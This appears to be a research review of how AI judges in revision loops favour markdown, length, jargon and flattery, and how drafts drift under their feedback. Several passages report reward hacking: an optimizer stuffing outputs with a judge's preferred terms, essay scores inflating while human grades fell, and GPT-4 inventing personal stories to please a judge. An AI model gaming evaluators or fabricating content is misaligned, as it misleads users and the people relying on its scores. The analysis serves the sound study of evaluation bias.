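Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, but the preference varied by subject. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Each of these figures comes from only ten pairs, shown in both orders. Still, the pattern makes sense if headings and code blocks help readers follow a technical answer but get in the way of a story, and part of the preference would then be good judgment.

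To see whether people shared the judges' preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased and that GPT-4o's choices are close to human ones.

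This result rests on only two readers, one of whom designed the test. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Even so, the human figure is at most 70% within the margin of error, well below both Gemini judges. The readers' difficulty in choosing between two versions is also evidence against a judge that nearly always chooses the same one.

Llama and the two Gemini judges preferred longer answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The negative scores are small, however. With 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 means it picked the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means it did so two more times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at +0.40, picked the longer answer 20 more times than the shorter one.

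In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model's attempt to expand an answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik counted whichever text was longer as the target, which is the right way to measure a preference for length. But in those 16 pairs the longer text was the original answer, not a padded version, and its extra words may have carried real content.

In the truncation test, Claude and GPT-4o nearly always picked the full answer over the cut one, so an inability to notice missing content doesn't explain why they didn't strongly favor padded answers. The test is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that only counted words would also have picked the full answer every time.

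Both judges lost their mild preference for shorter answers when Soumik changed the prompt. Telling them to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Combining this reasoning with a scoring rubric, and running each comparison in both orders, brought the scores to +0.28 and +0.14. The rubric, much like the ten qualities in *Self-Refine*, covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, but not brevity. That omission can't fully explain the change, since GPT-4o's score rose almost as much without the rubric.

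Step-by-step reasoning instead lowered the markdown score, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. None of the prompts Soumik tried reduced every judge's preference for length.

A judge can also agree with people more often while keeping its stylistic biases. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5%. Under the same prompt, Claude's markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score turned positive. Someone choosing a judge prompt for a revision loop by agreement with people would have picked the one with stronger stylistic preferences.

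### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested more features and used more human readers. They studied seven preference models, meaning models that stand in for human preferences between answers. Three were chat models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other four were reward models, which give each answer a number and which developers mainly use to train other models. The difference between two of these numbers gives the probability that one answer beats the other:

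P(R₁ beats R₂) = σ(W(R₁) − W(R₂))

Here W is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference in total score matters, so if a reward model adds 2 points for jargon, a jargon-filled answer will score the same as a plain answer whose content is worth 2 points more.

To make a matched pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of a feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites rather than using the original answer, because any rewrite by a model brings incidental changes, such as smoother phrasing, as the experiments on neutral rewriting found. If they had compared a rewrite with the original, a judge might have preferred the rewrite for its smoothness, and the researchers would have attributed the preference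 to jargon. With two rewrites, both texts have these side effects, although one has been through an extra round of rewriting.

The rewrites added length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreement with the user's views) or vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contain an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

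The matched-pair method is least suited to testing vagueness, because the two rewrites differ in content by design. The vague rewrite touched on many aspects of a topic without detail, and the specific one went deeper into a single aspect. A preference between them therefore isn't purely about style.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions needed expertise, which makes those verdicts less independent. The study then used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's:

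miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

where mᵢ is 1 if the model picks the version with more of the feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, hᵢ is the same for the human majority, and N is the number of pairs.

Both measures are needed. Suppose a model and a group of readers each prefer the longer answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs. Their skews are identical, yet the miscalibration is 100%.

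The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, where random choices would give about 50%. They picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They had no overall preference for jargon, but they picked the version with more of it 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. In the pairs testing vagueness, they picked the broader answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. One vague answer they preferred mentioned data, technology, evaluation, applications and challenges, with hardly any detail on each.

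The two kinds of preference model differed on sycophancy. The chat models picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. The reward models picked it slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's in 40.6% of pairs, a disagreement that skew alone would not show.

Reward models and people agreed most closely on structure. The models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time, people did so about equally often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Soumik's two readers, who were almost evenly split on markdown. Bharadwaj and colleagues had many more readers, and their questions came from chatbot users, whereas a fifth of Soumik's asked for creative writing. The appendix to Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also prints an instruction for removing flattery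 where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves unclear what the structured answers were compared with. For now, a judge's preference for lists may be a bias on some questions and a reasonable preference on others.

The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. They sampled 2,500 examples, each pairing an answer people had chosen with one they had rejected. When only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on such examples could learn to treat lists and technical terms as signs of quality.

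The imbalance in the training data explains some features better than others. It is large for structure, where the models' choices matched people's most closely, and slight for jargon, where they differed widely. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the link between the feature and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new matched pairs, so it can't explain why the models diverged from people on those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies weak patterns. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices, which is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it. The study didn't examine the training data of the three chat models, which favored sycophancy most strongly.

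The proposed correction adds new training examples. The researchers take a pair of answers in which neither has the feature, such as jargon, and have GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The reward model then trains on the new pair, with the original chosen answer still marked as better. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, the model can learn that jargon often appears in rejected answers.

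The correction cut the reward models' disagreement with people by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length, the models picked the longer version 15.2 points less often, which brought them closer to the human rate. But disagreement on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11, so it isn't clear that the models got better at telling which long answers people would like.

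The correction overshot on structure and sycophancy, which the reward models already favored no more often than people did. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though both increases are within the margin of error. Average disagreement still fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The approach changes the judge itself, unlike methods that correct statistically for length after the judge has given its verdicts. It requires access to the judge's parameters, which someone running a revision loop with a commercial chat model doesn't have.

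### When style competes with content

Matched pairs measure a judge's style preferences when the content is equally good. A preference that only breaks ties would do little harm, so it matters whether style can also outweigh better content.

Soumik tested five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark built to fool judges by pairing a clearly better answer with one that has superficial attractions. With a plain prompt, the share of pairs in which a judge picked the better answer ranged from 66.5% (Llama) to 83.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's result from 74% to 87% but made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges usually chose the answer with better content, but they still failed on a substantial minority of pairs.

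*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) removed the content altogether by testing models on sentences that sound deep but mean nothing. GPT-4 and most of the other models rated these sentences above the midpoint of a profoundness scale, and step-by-step reasoning had no statistical effect on the ratings. GPT-4 rated them below the midpoint, closer to people's ratings, only when the researchers put a few examples in the prompt.

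Newer models have a similar weakness. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP story in The Star, describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig asked GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. The starting text used three plain sentences to describe a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then added words from several categories, including references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeated the tests many times.

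The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument sometimes raised their rating of the argument and sometimes lowered it.

These texts are not matched pairs, because they lose content as they gain literary vocabulary. That makes the result more striking, since the vocabulary earned high marks with almost no meaning behind it. But the plain text, three flat sentences about a man in the rain, has little literary merit, and some human readers might also give a strange, vivid fragment a higher mark. The article gives neither the scores nor any human ratings of the same texts, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was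 not involved in the tests, told AFP that people may not be so different.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT's responses described some of the test phrases as a "literary experiment". Heilig took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen the work and changed the model to recognise the phrases. If so, the change was narrow, because later models still gave nonsense high ratings. More generally, once test sentences are published, a developer can train a model to recognise them without changing the preference they were meant to test.

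### Different judges, different drift

Familiarity may explain many of these preferences. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given language model, based on the probability the model assigns to it. If judges simply preferred text with low perplexity, their tastes might be broadly alike, and they would tend to reward the predictable wording that revisers already produce.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this idea on a different feature, the language of an answer. They gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, exam questions with one right answer and one wrong answer in different languages, then swapped which language had the right one. A judge's preference for English is

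accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

If a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 20 percentage points. Matched pairs are hard to build because they require two equally good answers, and swapping which language the correct answer is in removes that requirement. Researchers could test style the same way, by making the longer text correct in half of the pairs and the shorter text correct in the other half.

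Most judges favored the English answer when the question was in English, but they differed when it was in another language. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favored the language of the question. Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, explained only part of these preferences. In tests with M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between perplexity and preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, which accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation. Language still affected preference when perplexity was equal.

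Judges therefore reward different styles, so the direction of drift in a revision loop should depend on the judge. Going by Soumik's scores, Llama 3.3-70B or Gemini 2.5 Pro should make drafts longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a plain prompt should have little effect on length. The same Claude model with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric might lengthen them slightly. All of these judges except GPT-4o should push strongly toward markdown, provided that the reviser sometimes uses it, which it won't if it is told to write in plain paragraphs.

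These predictions come from single comparisons, and repeated revision can produce text outside the range those comparisons covered. Soumik's long answers were on average 2.8 times the length of the short ones. A judge that prefers 178 words to 64 may not prefer 1,000 words to 178, so its preference for longer text could disappear after a few rounds.

A stylistic preference that rarely affects the outcome in the first round of revision could decide most of the later rounds. Early drafts may differ a good deal in content, and on LLMBar content usually decided the verdict. Later drafts contain nearly the same information in slightly different words, as matched pairs do by design. If there are no ties, a judge with a preference of +0.40 for longer text picks the longer of two such drafts 70% of the time.

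## What a judge in the loop does to successive drafts

A judge can steer revision by requesting changes, by giving scores that the reviser tries to raise, or by choosing which draft goes on to the next round. Many loops combine these methods. Self-Refine, for example, used comments to guide each rewrite and scores to choose which draft to return.

### Requests, scores and selection

Written requests have the most direct effect because the reviser can carry them out. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, measured how often revisers do so. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote small data science projects with code and a short paper. A grader model scored every project on 26 rubric items and commented on each one, and the writer then revised the project, twice in all. When an item fell short of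 full marks, the writer changed a file connected to that item 76% of the time. After such a change, the item's score rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%.

A model that revises its answers to satisfy a judge will also follow the judge's bad advice. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges that lacked the information they needed to check an answer, such as one that saw the question and answer but not the source document. In a test on 300 responses, the answers got worse after each of three rounds of this feedback. The feedback may not have caused all of the decline, however. On HaluEval, a benchmark for factual errors, answers ended 0.037 below their starting score with this kind of feedback and 0.030 below it in the control, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

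A reviser that sees only a score has to guess what to change, or try several changes and see which ones raise the score, and this search can find shortcuts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. In a similar case, reported in Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. In both cases the optimizer was revising a prompt, the standing instructions for another model, so the shortcut affected every later output, whereas in an ordinary revision loop it would affect only one text.

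A judge's scoring error does harm only if it varies with something the reviser can change. As Wahi points out, a judge that scores every text too high by the same amount still ranks the texts correctly. An extra 0.005 points for every word, however, favors longer drafts.

In pure selection, the reviser writes several drafts and the judge picks one but gives no feedback. If the judge picks from four drafts, a single round can make a text at most four times as likely as it would be without the judge, because the text has to be among the four to be picked. These limits multiply when each round starts from the previous winner. After five rounds the limit is 4⁵ = 1,024 times, so selection could in principle make a rare ending almost certain.

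Selection can also discard things the judge doesn't see. In Lin (2026), *Reels-RSI*, an agent rewrote the instructions that a second agent followed to make short explainer videos. The system kept the new instructions if a judge preferred the resulting videos, based only on still frames and a summary of the storyboard. The judge preferred them by 11 votes to 1 on the four topics used to develop the instructions. Lin then read the scripts for all eight topics in the test and found that the new versions had dropped 13 facts and added six, at almost the same length. The video about the seasons no longer included the fact that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, which corrects the common misconception about their cause.

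The 11–1 result was also much weaker evidence than it looked, because the judge picked whichever video came second 81% of the time, and the new videos came second in two votes out of three. The experiment therefore shows that a judge choosing between videos can let facts disappear, but not that it preferred videos with fewer facts. It also compared two sets of instructions, not successive drafts of one script.

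### A toy model of the judge's push

A toy model with invented numbers helps to separate the judge's effect from the reviser's. Let x be the number of words in a draft and x′ the number after one more round:

x′ = l + s(x − l) + d

Here l is the length toward which neutral rewriting would move the text (its attractor position), s is the share of the draft's distance from l that survives one round, and d is the number of words the judge's influence adds per round. The length stops changing when x′ = x, which happens at

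x* = l + d / (1 − s)

Suppose that l = 500 words, s = 0.6 and d = 80 words. Drafts settle at 500 words without the judge and at 500 + 80/0.4 = 700 words with it. The judge adds 80 words each round, and 60% of any added length carries over to the next round, so the total increase approaches 80 + 48 + 28.8 + … = 200 words.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
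| Short draft, no judge | 400 | 440 | 464 | 478 | 500 |
| Short draft, judge | 400 | 520 | 592 | 635 | 700 |
| Long draft, no judge | 1,000 | 800 | 680 | 608 | 500 |
| Long draft, judge | 1,000 | 880 | 808 | 765 | 700 |

If the judge awards 0.005 points for every extra word, the short draft's score rises by 1.5 points with no change in quality. A third of that gain would have occurred without the judge's influence, because neutral rewriting alone would have lengthened the draft from 400 words to 500.

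The long draft loses 300 words and 1.5 points under the same judge. Even so, the judge makes both drafts longer than neutral rewriting does over the same number of rounds, by 80 words after one round, 128 after two and 157 after three. Someone who compared only the long draft's first and last versions might miss this effect and conclude that the judge liked brevity.

In this model, the judge doesn't make different drafts more alike than neutral rewriting would. The gap between the short and long drafts shrinks from 600 words to 360, then 216, then 130, with or without the judge, because the judge shifts both drafts' lengths by the same amount. A judge that favored texts close to 700 words would instead lengthen short drafts and shorten long ones, which amounts to a smaller s.

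The weakest assumption is that d stays constant. A judge might stop suggesting additions once a draft is long enough, and the push would then fade. But the push may continue if the judge's instructions require a suggestion every time.

### The essay-editing experiment

The best-known test of a judge's effect over several rounds used an instruction of that kind. Pan and colleagues took 23 personal essays people had written for college applications and put each through five rounds of self-refinement. GPT-3.5 both judged and revised the essays in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did both in another. The researchers chose essays partly because their quality is a matter of taste, which leaves room for continued revision.

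In each round, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, detail and style, and the judge also gave an overall score. The reviser saw the comments, the scores and the rubric. The judge had instructions to suggest improvements even if the essay was well written, and the reviser had instructions to edit the essay instead of copying it. The newest draft always went on to the next round, whatever its score, so the judge influenced the essay through comments and scores but didn't choose which drafts to keep.

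The study also varied whether the judge and the reviser each saw one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which made four combinations. With 23 essays in each combination, this produced 92 chains of drafts for each model, or 460 revised essays.

Pan and colleagues used two sets of outside scores as a check. For the first, they hired 23 human graders, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities, and tested them first on essays of known quality. Three people graded each essay using the same rubric as the model. No grader scored two drafts from the same chain or saw the exchange that had produced an essay. The second set came from the same language model acting as an outside judge, without access to the earlier exchange.

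GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge in the loop gave the revised essays much higher scores than the human graders did. By the last round its scores had levelled off, while the human scores had fallen. The outside judge's scores stayed close to the human ones.

The human scores kept rising along with the judge's on only one rubric item, conventions. For depth, detail and style, the human scores improved for one round at most, then levelled off or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar and punctuation have fairly clear rules, so the judge and the human graders were probably looking for the same thing there, while the other items leave more to interpretation.

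The gap also depended on how many previous rounds the judge and reviser could see. It was clear when both saw the same number, and larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

GPT-4 did better. The scores it gave were still higher than the human scores, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose toward the end instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

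Reward hacking here means a gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, which can appear even if the essays don't get worse. With GPT-3.5, the gap had appeared and the essays had also gotten worse by the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores overstated an improvement that the human graders also saw.

### From the first draft to the last

The study's appendix includes one complete GPT-3.5 chain, from the setting in which both roles saw three previous rounds. The essay is by a student who had founded a school choral speaking team. When most members missed a practice, the student went home blaming them. The student then read a quotation on a bookmark about inspiring people instead of forcing them and tried a different approach, and several days of shared lunches brought the team together. The essay ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?"

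The judge first criticized the essay for lacking vivid sensory description. The reviser responded mostly by strengthening adjectives and adverbs. The "heavy" rain became "torrential", and the wind, which had howled "loudly" in the first revision, howled "relentlessly" in the second. The student now muttered encouragement while "driven by determination". One of the original's few images, a shadow enveloping the student, became "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". The judge then praised the essay's vivid sensory descriptions.

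The five middle paragraphs did not change after the first round, and after the second round only the ending changed. The reviser added a moral about trust and leadership after the joke, later cut the joke, and kept extending the moral. By the last draft, the student had become "a more empathetic, understanding, and effective leader".

The table gives the judge's scores, which in this example include a fifth item, originality. The last column gives the number of words in the closing reflection, which begins at "Looking back".

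| Draft | Style | Depth | Detail | Originality | Conventions | Total | Words in the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 29 | 65 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 38 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 43 | 98 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 43 | 132 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 | 165 |

Drafts 2 and 3 are identical. The judge's comments on draft 2 contained only praise, and the reviser returned the same text despite its instruction to make real edits. The judge then repeated its earlier praise, added a complaint about missing specifics, and took two points off for detail and one for depth, lowering the total from 43 to 40. Since the text hadn't changed, either the judge's scores vary by chance or they depend on the earlier exchange, which by then included draft 2 and the comments on it. Every later total is also 43 or 40, so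 the scores show no improvement after the second round.

The judge was right to ask for specifics about how the student had won over the team. A few details about those lunches might have helped the essay, but only the student knew them. The reviser wrote general remarks about empathy and inclusiveness instead, and the total went back up to 43. In the last round the judge again asked for details about the lunches.

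GPT-4 dealt with the same problem by making things up. Its example began as short advice about happiness with no personal stories, and the judge asked for some. By the second round, the essay had an anecdote about the writer's lonely semester at college, including a quotation from the philosopher Seneca. By the third, it had a story about a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer with wise advice. The judge wrote that the first story made the essay more relatable and the second strengthened its depth, and gave the third draft full marks on every item.

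In a college application, invented experiences are a serious fault. The human graders had little chance of noticing them, because they didn't see the earlier drafts. Part of the late rise in GPT-4's human scores may therefore come from invented stories. These two essays show how the text changed, but the appendix gives only the judge's scores for them, not the human graders'.

The GPT-4 example also shows that praise can affect what stays in a text. The first revision introduced an "elusive butterfly of happiness" and a pair of tinted glasses. The judge praised both metaphors in every later round, and both survived to the end. Four of the five sets of comments on the revised drafts also asked for more sensory description. This resembles the constant push in the toy model, because the requests continued however much description the drafts contained.

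### What the history adds

Two of the study's results show that a fixed bias toward heightened prose and a moral at the end, in both GPT-3.5's feedback and its scores, can't be the whole explanation. The outside judge was the same model with the same rubric, so a fixed bias should have inflated its scores too, but they stayed close to the human ones. The bias was also presumably the same in all four settings, yet the gap was clear in only two.

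A fixed taste may still explain what the judge asked for. The rubric reserves its highest marks for vivid details, metaphoric language and a reflection that leaves readers with ideas to ponder, and the judge asked for much the same things in its comments. The changes in the essays could therefore come largely from the rubric, and the inflated scores from the earlier exchange. In the toy model, taste would determine d, and the earlier exchange would add points unrelated to x. Those extra points did not affect which draft survived, because the newest draft always went forward, but they would matter a great deal to someone who used the scores to choose a draft or decide when to stop revising.

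It is less clear why the history should raise scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge and reviser with the same model and context misread the rubric in the same way, so the revisions move toward text that both overrate. This fits the finding that sharing the history matters more than its length.

Alternatively, a judge may score a draft higher because it follows the judge's advice, or just because it is a later draft. This explanation is simpler, but if it were right, scores should be inflated whenever the judge can see an earlier round, which it could in all four settings. Two of those settings showed no significant gap, which is weak evidence against the explanation. With 23 essays per setting, a real gap could easily miss statistical significance, and a significant gap in one setting may not be much larger than a nonsignificant gap in another.

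One way to separate these explanations would be to show the judge an unrevised essay with an invented history of drafts and advice. If the essay scored higher with the history than without it, the history alone would be enough to raise the score.

Rising scores are hard to interpret when the judge knows it is reading a revision. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote stories and another edited them. The average score given by one small editor model, Gemma2 2B, rose from 74% after the first pass to 91% after the last. But after the first pass, the editor's prompt identified the story as a revision and included a question about whether it was an improvement. The stories may well have improved, but the prompt could also have raised the scores.

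### Fault reports that lost technical detail

A judge can also do harm when its criteria are reasonable. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes fault reports for telecommunications support tickets. The system gathers evidence from equipment logs, similar past tickets and technical documents. A judge then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on root cause, specificity of the fix, grounding in evidence, coverage and focus. If any score is 3 or lower, the system sends follow-up questions to the agents that search the evidence and revises the report with their answers.

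A separate model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored the reports from 0 to 5. Unlike the judge in the loop, it could compare them with the fault analyses that engineers had written. Javaji and colleagues followed 674 tickets through all five judged rounds, counting the first draft as a round:

| Outside score | First draft | First revision | Fourth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
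| Completeness | 4.26 | 4.34 | 4.36 |
| Relevance | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.84 |
| Clarity | 4.91 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Technical depth | 4.36 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Overall | 4.24 | 4.14 | 4.12 |

Completeness rose by 0.10 and technical depth fell by 0.53, and nearly all of that drop came in the first revision. By the end, 47.2% of the reports had lost technical depth and only 10.5% had gained any. The reports were also 19% longer.

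Javaji and colleagues explain that the judge's requests for broader coverage led the reviser to replace error codes, parameter values and log identifiers with more general explanation. An engineer trying to fix a fault would usually prefer the error code.

The way the judge measured grounding may have contributed. It scored the fraction of a report's technical identifiers that could be traced to the evidence. A report with ten genuine error codes gets full marks on this measure, and so does the same report with eight of them deleted. The criteria for root cause and fix did require specifics, but they evidently weren't enough to keep the details from being cut.

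This result is easier to explain than the essay scores because it requires no effect of history. The judge's feedback called for coverage, and the revisions added some but lost detail, which the judge measured poorly. However, the experiment had no neutral rewriting for comparison, so some of the detail might have disappeared without a judge. Each round also introduced new evidence, so the drafts changed in more than style. The 674 tickets were the ones the judge kept sending back, not a random sample. The outside scores come from one language model, and no engineers confirmed that they would miss what the reports lost.

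### Loops with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with current models. The closest recent study, by Alexander, compares revision with and without feedback, but it uses other models to grade the results and has no human graders for the projects.

Each of the seven models served as both writer and grader, giving 49 pairs, and each pair went through the process three times. The average score from the grader in the loop rose from 59% for the first submission to 76% for the third. About a third of this increase came from fewer projects getting zero for rule violations such as using made-up data. The grader received the rubric, the current files and a report on whether the code ran, so the effect of history that Pan and colleagues found could have had little influence on its scores.

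Each final project was graded by the six models that hadn't written it. Projects revised with feedback averaged 73%, while those revised as many times without feedback averaged 65%. Much of that difference came from one weak writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often made up its data and rarely corrected this until a grader pointed it out. Its projects averaged 45% with feedback and 8% without. The other six writers averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 94% and 93%.

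Feedback therefore helped most when it identified a serious error the writer had overlooked. For the strongest writers, nearly all the benefit came from another chance to work on the project. Four of the seven models also scored within three points of their result with feedback when they had all the time and tool use in a single session.

Models scored their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher on average than the other models did, but the gap varied widely. Haiku 4.5 overrated its own work by 37 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 23, while Opus 5.5 underrated its own by 7 and GPT-6 Sol by 3. The average gap seems to support the worry about self-refinement, but much of it may be leniency rather than favoritism, because the models that gave their own work high scores also tended to score other models' work highly.

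Alexander also tested what the graders would miss by planting seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only simulated data substantially affected the score, so a writer could introduce or leave other faults with little penalty. The median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over the three submissions, but the judge didn't necessarily cause that growth, as the toy model's short draft shows.

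Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, made the comparison with plain revision on drafts of patent applications. GPT-5.6 Sol revised drafts for nine inventions, either with a judge's detailed report or on a plain request to improve them. The same judge scored the results out of ten:

| Reasoning setting | First draft | Round 4, plain request | Round 4, judge's report |
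|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Plain revision produced 70% of the total gain at the lower setting and about half at the higher one. Adding the judge's report produced the rest. With the report, scores were still rising in the fourth round, when plain revision had begun to level off. This pattern could mean that the report made the drafts better, or that it helped the reviser please that particular judge.

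A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts to check the judge. The judge's overall scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's but tended to rise and fall with them (correlation 0.72). By Wahi's argument, the difference in level alone would be harmless. A bigger problem is that the two sets of scores had almost no correlation for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects (0.10), or for how well the application would withstand examination (0.04). On those two items, the loop could raise the judge's score without improving the draft by the attorney's standards. The attorney did not score successive rounds, so it isn't known whether the two sets of scores diverged over time as they did for the essays.

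A second AI reviewer can partly check whether revisions improve a paper or only please the first reviewer. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a model revised scientific papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, and that reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Scores from a separate system, Stanford Reviewer, were different but also rose steadily. Revision without fresh comments improved the papers much less. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the gains were real and did not come from pleasing one reviewer. The agreement between the two reviewers makes it less likely that the revisions only pleased the first, but two AI reviewers can share a preference. The 6.53 average is also somewhat inflated, because choosing each paper's highest-scoring revision favors lucky scores as well as good papers.

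The same caution applies to *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of conference reviewing. After one revision based on AI reviews, the scores of rejected papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for those written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for those written by people. Some of these papers had probably scored low by chance the first time, and would have scored higher on a second reading without any changes.

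Direct evidence from human readers is scarce, and some of it favors the loop. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three people compared 40 pairs of stories based on Persian proverbs without knowing which version had been revised with feedback. All three preferred the revised versions overall, one of them by 29 to 11. They compared only the first and final drafts, so their choices can't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback rather than the extra rewriting.

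## Length and polish

When models revise a text repeatedly without a judge, some shorten it and others lengthen it. The effect on polish is more consistent. Six recent models from three developers all made people's writing more formal in a single rewrite.

### Three causes of growth in length

When revision makes a text longer, the cause may be the instruction, the judge's preferences, or how readily the reviser adds and deletes words. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the other two fixed, and few experiments have done that.

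Changes in length and conciseness can reflect the instructions given. The prompt for the GPT-5.5 abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* asked for conciseness and ruled out new information. A Gemini judge rated ten of the abstracts for conciseness on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.9 for the originals to 5.0 after ten rounds. In Alexander's experiment, however, the median paper grew by about a fifth over three submissions. The rubric offered 10 points for describing the dataset and all its variables, and another 10 for an in-depth appendix on surveys or sampling. Conciseness was only one part of an item worth 6 points. It would be hard to earn the 10-point awards without writing more, so the growth in those papers isn't evidence of padding.

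Vague instructions leave the reviser more to decide. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations on ideas, code and mathematics. Some used requests as vague as "improve it", and others gave a specific goal. The specific requests reliably changed the quality they named. After the first few turns, the vague requests often brought no further improvement or made correct answers wrong.

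A judge's taste can affect length in either direction, since some judges prefer longer answers and others don't. A judge can also stop a text from growing. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) gives an example of a chain of refinements that became wordier without a judge. With a judge in each round, the loop could reject a worse draft and end when further changes no longer helped. This is one example, not a measured average, but it suggests that judges don't cause all growth in length.

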